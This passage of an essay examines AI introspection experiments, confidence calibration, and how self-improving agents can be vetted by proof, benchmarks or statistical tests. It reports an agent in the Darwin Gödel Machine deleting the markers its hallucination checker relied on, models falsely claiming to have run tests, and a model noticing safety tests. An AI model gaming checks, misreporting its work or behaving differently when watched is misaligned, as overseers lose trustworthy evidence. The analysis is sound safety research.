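Other tests found no advantage. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test involving temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged whether the temperature had been low or high. The researchers compared its judgements with those of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than that of others. This isn't very surprising, because temperature takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has to infer it from the text, as any other reader would.

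A more direct method is to change a model's internal state and test whether the model can detect the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with models made by Anthropic, where he works. He found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the network's internal activity after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activity for other words. He then added the pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said yes before using the word and correctly identified the concept.

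At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

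A model's reports about its intentions can also be manipulated. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activity, but anyone who can alter that activity can get the model to say it intended something it didn't choose.

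Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models recognise injections as such. They roughly reproduced Lindsey's result in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, two models with published weights. They then added trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers added "the text manipulated me" as a third possible answer, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may only be noticing that something is odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect an injection without being able to tell what was injected.

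Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they would hold to a fact when a prompt contradicted it. On one version, Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time, while a simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent. The comparison was uneven because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples and the model from only 30. Still, the names alone contain enough information to match the model's score, so that score doesn't require introspection.

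Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment they credit to Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, although nothing in the question revealed them. They could be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing what they are doing at the time. Such knowledge might be enough to predict a successor. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not hold for newer ones.

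### Confidence and self-criticism

An agent that relies on its own conclusions needs an accurate estimate of how often they are right. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7 percentage points after its initial training on text to 7.4 points after the further training that made it a useful assistant.

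Models can be far worse at judging their performance on a whole task. In a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues, a version of Google's Gemini had to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. It predicted it would get about 10 right, but on average it got fewer than one. Afterwards, it estimated it had got about 14 right. People were overconfident too, but they tended to lower their estimates after doing badly.

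Reviewing their own work doesn't always help models either. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jie Huang and colleagues, who asked models to check their own reasoning without telling them whether it was right. After two rounds of this, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89 percent. However, OpenAI reported later in 2024 that reinforcement learning had taught its o1 model to recognise and correct its mistakes while still working on a problem.

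Models also tend to favour their own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair about 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training models to do this better also strengthened their preference for their own summaries. Such a model might too easily approve a successor that writes as it does. An agent facing the Löbian obstacle has the opposite problem, since it can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

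### Does self-reference cause any of these failures?

The yes-or-no question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" makes a model fail in the way that Gödel's and Turing's arguments rely on. Whichever answer the model gives, the other one was right. Training cannot prevent this, although a second model that sees the first one's reply can easily give the right answer.

None of the experiments above depends on a question like this. What the model says doesn't affect whether its answer to some other prompt will favour the long-term option, or whether a sketch shows a dog. A limit that followed from Gödel's theorem also wouldn't disappear with more training or a better prompt, whereas both can change these failures. GPT-4's confidence became less accurate after further training, and its successors learned to correct more of their mistakes. Someone could solve the temperature problem by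 writing the temperature into the prompt. In Lindsey's experiments, none of the models with only their initial training on text identified injections more often than they raised false alarms. Some models with further training did, though they still missed most injections.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Kleene's theorem that a program can use its own complete text. They construct a program that simulates itself and can modify the simulated copy, so self-reference doesn't rule out a complete self-model. They argue that current language models lack one, but they present this as a judgment about how the models are built, which the theorem alone doesn't imply. The likely reasons they list include incomplete access to the model's own workings and a limited number of computation steps.

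A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, so the network can't run a full copy of itself within that pass and still have layers left over. But an agent with access to its own weights could run the copy separately on a computer. With random sampling turned off and everything else the same, the copy's answer to a prompt would match the agent's. Running the copy takes at least as long as answering the prompt, and it predicts the agent's answer to every prompt except those that lead the agent to run the copy and then do the opposite.

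## Can testing replace proof over a long series of self-modifications?

An agent that can run a copy of itself can also run a proposed successor and see what it does before handing over control. Such testing falls short of proof, but people rely on it for nearly everything they build. In 2013, several researchers debated online whether testing would be enough for an agent that repeatedly rewrites itself.

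### A billion changes to one mind

Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, doubted that Löb's theorem would trouble real AI systems. People predict their own behaviour well enough to get by, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Researchers also routinely prove facts about how programs behave, though no procedure can do this for every program. He thought a self-modifying agent could choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every move between regions that a new program might cause. For a water tank, the regions might be ranges of water level. If no series of listed moves ends in an overflow, the new program is safe, and a computer can check this because the list is finite.

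Another participant, who worked on program analysis, objected that undecidability is a constant obstacle. Researchers in that field cope by designing languages and methods in which the undecidable cases can't arise, which is close to what Steinhardt was recommending.

Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but she doubted that it could provide enough confidence. She asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain trying to become far more intelligent while keeping its values, which would take billions of mostly small changes. If the emulation approved them with ordinary human care, she expected it to end up with different values or stop working. If it instead worked out how sure it needed to be about each change, it would find that it couldn't be that sure and would give up on most of them. The only way she knew to reach the necessary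 confidence was formally verified proof.

She also thought Steinhardt's method would not work for later programs in the series. Designers can analyse the first program in detail, but the millionth will use principles they don't understand. The designers would have to argue that each program builds only safe successors, and the first program would need the same argument, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

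Another participant described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also contains a button that kills a puppy, so a safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing it. Suppose the robot is now allowed to rewrite its own code and proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. The module presumably wouldn't have to refuse, because the two routines produce the same output. Much self-improvement could be of this kind, and the obstacle doesn't affect it. Changes to the safety module itself, or to the part of the robot that makes plans, are much harder to judge.

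Christiano's view was between the other two. He accepted justified beliefs from any source, including experience, and didn't require proofs about an agent's program. But he pointed out that nobody had a formal account of how an agent could conclude that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate. People reason this way, so he expected such an account to exist and thought it worth finding. Three years later, work on logical induction provided part of it, but only for beliefs, not decisions, and only in the long run.

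By the end, Steinhardt and Fallenstein agreed on where they differed. Steinhardt thought it likely that some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic is safe enough for self-modification, while Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely.

### What MIRI conceded in 2016

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess three of MIRI's papers. One of its advisers thought that problems with self-reference probably don't affect a probabilistic reasoner that judges its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* and agreed with most of this. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research can influence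 which kind of system comes first.

Soares did reject one of the advisers' arguments, that real agents will escape the problem because they use heuristics. He answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He was right that diagonal arguments also apply outside logic. But Christiano's self-describing probabilities are a counterexample to the general claim about approximations, since they work even though the exact self-knowledge they approximate would be contradictory.

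The same adviser suggested giving an agent a large but finite amount of self-trust. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but said MIRI had never planned to run agents of this kind. MIRI treated the obstacle as a sign of a gap in the theory of reasoning and hoped to learn from it. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it also means MIRI wasn't using the obstacle to predict how a real system would fail.

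The internal reviewer of another paper preferred to ask whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now, rather than what it does in the limit. The reviewer's example was Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Researchers corrected this bias with double Q-learning, which also improved performance. The correction made the learner's estimates more trustworthy without any theory of self-reference.

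### How much testing a billion changes would take

Fallenstein gave no figures, but suppose an agent will make a billion changes to itself, any of which might cause an irreversible disaster, and we accept a total risk of 1 percent. If we divide that risk equally, each change may carry a risk of at most 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

Suppose a change causes a disaster with probability p, and we can run harmless, independent trials in which a disaster would show up. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ᵖⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below 10⁻¹¹, we need that probability to be at most 0.05 when p = 10⁻¹¹, which requires pn to be about 3 and n to be about 3 × 10¹¹. At a million trials per second, testing one change would take three and a half days, and testing a billion changes one after another would take more than nine million years.

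The agent can manage with fewer trials, because it doesn't need to be confident about each change separately. The total risk depends on how often a change passes its trials and then fails in use, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. Very risky changes rarely pass and very safe ones rarely fail, so this probability is highest in between, at a p of about 1/n, where it is about 0.37/n. Keeping it below 10⁻¹¹ takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁰ trials per change, which is an eighth of the earlier number but still far too many for a billion changes.

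On these assumptions, Fallenstein was right. But the calculation assumes that the agent approves every change separately and can never undo one. Training a neural network also involves a great many small changes to its weights, but developers test the result instead of approving each change. If our agent tested itself only after every million changes, it would need 1,000 approvals, and each could carry a risk of 10⁻⁵. This is safe only if the untested versions can't do harm in the meantime.

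Undoing mistakes helps in a similar way. If someone notices and reverses 999 of every 1,000 failures before they do lasting damage, each change can be 1,000 times more likely to fail without increasing the risk of lasting damage.

| Situation | Risk allowed per approval | Failure-free trials per approval |
|---|---|---|
| A billion separate approvals, no undoing | 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 999 in 1,000 failures reversed | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ |
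| One approval per million changes | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| One approval per million changes, and 999 in 1,000 failures reversed | 10⁻² | 300 |

In the last row, 300 trials are enough, compared with 300 billion in the first. But a change might also damage the means of detecting failures, for example by switching off the alarm on the water tank. Those failures would be among the hardest to reverse, so the figure of 999 in 1,000 would have to include them.

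If the agent doesn't know how many changes it will make, the risk allowed for each change has to shrink over time, as it did for a successor that makes many decisions. Suppose the kth change is allowed a risk of 1 percent divided by k(k + 1), which keeps the total below 1 percent. The first 31,000 or so changes are then allowed more risk than if the 1 percent were split equally among a billion changes. But the billionth change is allowed a risk of only 10⁻²⁰, and testing it would take 3 × 10²⁰ trials.

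### When errors have a common cause

Adding up the risks gives the right total only if failures rarely coincide. Suppose instead that every change is safe as long as one shared assumption is true, such as that a proof checker works correctly. If that assumption has a 0.5 percent chance of being false, the total risk is at most 0.5 percent, however many changes there are.

If every proof in the series uses the same premises and the same checker, the risk that these are wrong doesn't grow with the number of changes. This is a better argument for proof than the one about confidence in each change, because nobody can be so sure of a proof's premises that the chance of error is only one in a hundred billion.

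A common cause of error makes testing less reliable. A trillion trials of a valve controller in dry weather provide no information about how it will perform in a flood. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the controller has a fault these trials can't reveal, running more of them won't reduce that chance.

Proofs about the world can have similar blind spots. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that an agent builds its model of the world from limited observations with limited computing power, and has to start from arbitrary assumptions about which worlds are probable. Anything it proves about the world is therefore at best probable, even about its own internal states, because they are states of a physical machine. Hibbard concludes that designers should estimate and reduce the risk of failure instead of looking for certainty. He also recommends testing a system even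 when it has supposedly been proved safe, as chip makers do with processors.

Hibbard is right that proof can't remove the risk, but some of the premises a proof can depend on are much more reliable than others. A proof that a program never sends the command "open valve" during a flood alarm depends mainly on how the processor works, which engineers have tested very thoroughly. Proving that the valve's owner will be glad about this requires a model of people, which is far less certain.

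### Proof as the entry requirement

Proposed designs for self-improving agents differ mainly in the evidence they require before a change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set the strictest standard. His machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its own program, its rewards and its environment. Because the environment may be random, the machine can prove statements about expected reward. It searches for a new program together with a proof that switching to it *now* has higher expected utility than leaving everything as it is.

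A Gödel machine that keeps its current code also keeps searching, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Suppose the machine finds a change worth 5 points but would probably find one worth 8 if it searched for another minute. It can't prove that it should switch now unless waiting would lose more points than the better change would add. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

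He recognised that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, but this didn't worry him, because if there is no such proof, "then humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest point of his argument, since engineers routinely adopt improvements without proof because they did well in tests. For a system built on a language model, test results may be the only evidence available. A new search tool might improve one model's performance and worsen another's, and nobody can work out from the models' weights which will happen.

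### Benchmarks instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the proof requirement. Its agents use a language model to write code, and they can edit their own programs but not the model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that has scored well and has few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

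Over 80 rounds with the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on the benchmark Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one 59.5 percent.

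These gains are too large to be chance, but the gains at some individual steps could be. The system tested most agents on 60 or fewer SWE-bench problems and only the most promising on 200. For an agent that solves about half of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 60 problems and 7 with 200. Many comparisons between a parent and its offspring are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

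The archive makes such mistakes less serious, because the system never has to rely on its latest agent. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have removed them. Keeping a doubtful agent in an archive is easy to reverse, unlike permanently handing control to it.

### An agent that removed the evidence

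Zhang and colleagues also used their system to fix a fault. In long conversations, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it hadn't run anything. To catch this, the researchers' program put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding this imitation and actually using its tools.

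One agent reached the perfect score after two modifications to its code. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker found no imitations even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool output from its replies.

More testing would not have exposed the first agent. It would have kept scoring 2, because the error was in what the score measured. The researchers found the error by reading the changed code. They had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report that the agents cheated more often when they could see those functions.

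Even in this system, the agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. Later designs relax this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades (an agent and all its descendants). This is closer to Schmidhuber's original question of what a change would eventually lead to, not only how the next version would score.

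### A budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system compares a candidate with the current version on fresh test cases and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough. Before the first test, the designers choose a limit, such as 5 percent, on the probability of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Each attempt uses up part of this limit, even if the system rejects the candidate. In one schedule, the kth attempt uses the limit divided by k(k + 1), like the shrinking allowance above.

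This kind of testing is surprisingly cheap. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the true improvement is μ, the probability of accepting a useless change must be at most α, and the probability of missing the improvement at most β. By their formula, the number of test cases needed is about

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For an improvement of 0.05 and a 10 percent chance of missing it, this gives about 11,000 cases when α is 1 percent and 34,000 when α is 10⁻¹¹, so making the allowed error a billion times smaller only triples the number of cases. The disaster calculation gave a very different result because disasters almost never occur in a trial, whereas every trial provides some information about an average score. The certificate shows only that the average has improved, and Wu and colleagues state that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses in rare cases.

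The formula also shows why a billion certified improvements are out of reach. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1 in total, so a billion improvements would average at most 10⁻⁹ each. Detecting an improvement that small would take nearly 10²⁰ cases. Wu and colleagues prove a more general limit. If the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed bound, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite.

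In one experiment, an image classifier was trained for 90 passes through the data, then training was continued at several different learning rates. On 25,000 test images, the best candidate got 3,941 right that the current version had got wrong, and 954 wrong that the current version had got right, so the system accepted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better in development, but on a fresh test it gained only 401 images and lost 405, so the system kept the version it had.

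The benefit of the error budget itself was less clear. In a task about choosing settings for a numerical method, a gate that accepted any change that looked better after eight tests made at least one mistake in 76.5 percent of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none in 2,000 runs and achieved a slightly better final result, but it used about nine times as many tests. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5 percent chance of error on each attempt and had no lifetime budget, also made no mistakes and needed fewer tests than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

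In four simulated settings, the lifetime budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from between 3 and 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and harmful changes were very rarely accepted under either gate. Its stricter tests also missed useful changes, and the final result was worse in all four settings. This is partly because the error level allowed for each attempt shrinks as attempts accumulate. With at most 512 observations, the test detected a modest improvement 29 percent of the time at an error level of 5 percent, but less than 5 percent of the time at the level allowed for the tenth attempt.

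Certificates are also easy to get wrong. In the current version of their paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the published bounds don't support them. This design also allows less self-modification than Schmidhuber's, because the system must not be able to edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

### Allowing a share of bad changes

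A limit on the chance of ever making a mistake becomes very strict over a long series of changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Each accepted change makes room for more risk later, since one mistake among 20 changes is a smaller share than one among two. A language model reviews each proposal and sets how much of the allowed risk to use on it. Poor judgments by the model don't break the guarantee, because it sets this amount before the system receives the test results.

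Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any change that scores higher than the current version. On three benchmarks with two language models, an average of 46 percent of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not real improvements, compared with under 3 percent for TRUST. The largest fall in performance during a run was about 5 percentage points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. TRUST also achieved higher final scores than the other statistical gates they tried.

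Since the agent learns from earlier results, its proposals may come to fit the particular test problems. TRUST therefore requires stronger evidence when a problem is likely to have been used before. Designers must choose how much stronger, and the guarantee holds only if this adjustment is at least as large as the actual bias from reuse.

TRUST can also allow small losses so that it doesn't reject harmless changes. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 20 changes with losses of 0.9 points each would all be acceptable, but their losses would add up to 18 points. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 for medical software that keeps changing after approval and called it bio-creep.

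| Design | Evidence for a change | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Proof that switching now is best | Every change is useful if the axioms are true | Ignores improvements it can't prove |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark results | None | Agents can cheat on the benchmark |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Test on fresh cases | Small chance of ever accepting a non-improvement | Misses more improvements as the series goes on |
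| TRUST | Test that corrects for reused cases | Small expected share of bad changes | The number of bad changes can keep growing |

A limit on the share of bad changes suits an agent that answers questions or writes code, since a bad change lowers its score by a few points and a later change can make up for it. Such a limit would not have satisfied Fallenstein, because at 5 percent, a billion accepted changes could include 50 million bad ones.

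Wu and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026. Biswa Sengupta's SEA builds a larger agent around tests with an error budget, but leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent's own changes alter the situations it faces. Safe Harness, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, distinguishes agents that stop improving because they run out of good proposals from agents that stop because their tests can't confirm the good proposals they have.

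### Approving the next language model

Companies that develop large language models also rely on tests before releasing a new model, though people make the final decision. They publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

AI companies approve far fewer successors than Fallenstein imagined. If a company released 100 models and accepted a total risk of disaster of 1 percent, each model could carry a risk of one in 10,000. About 30,000 failure-free trials would be enough to show this, and they would be easy to run if each trial were a conversation or a short task. But each trial would have to represent everything a model does with millions of users over its whole time in use. The model would also have to behave the same way in the trials as it does elsewhere.

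That second condition may not hold. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the results partly measure how well the testers disguised the test. If it recognises 99 percent of the tests, only 300 of the 30,000 trials show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Those 300 may also be the least useful, because a test of something dangerous is probably harder to disguise than a test of something ordinary.

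In 2015, Hibbard proposed testing AI systems in a simulated world and considered a similar problem, that a system might work out it was in a simulation and try to bribe the people running it. To prevent this, he suggested defining the system's goal entirely in terms of the simulated world and letting nobody look at the simulation until it had ended. The system would then have no reason to care about the real world and no way to bargain with anyone in it. This works only if designers can write the goal down, which they can't do for the goals a language model picks up in training.

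Companies can also learn from real use, which has no signs of a test for a model to detect. They can release a model to a few users first, watch for problems and withdraw it if necessary. Withdrawing a model is a way to undo mistakes, which made a large difference in the earlier arithmetic. Companies can do this while the model runs only on their own computers, but not after they publish its weights.
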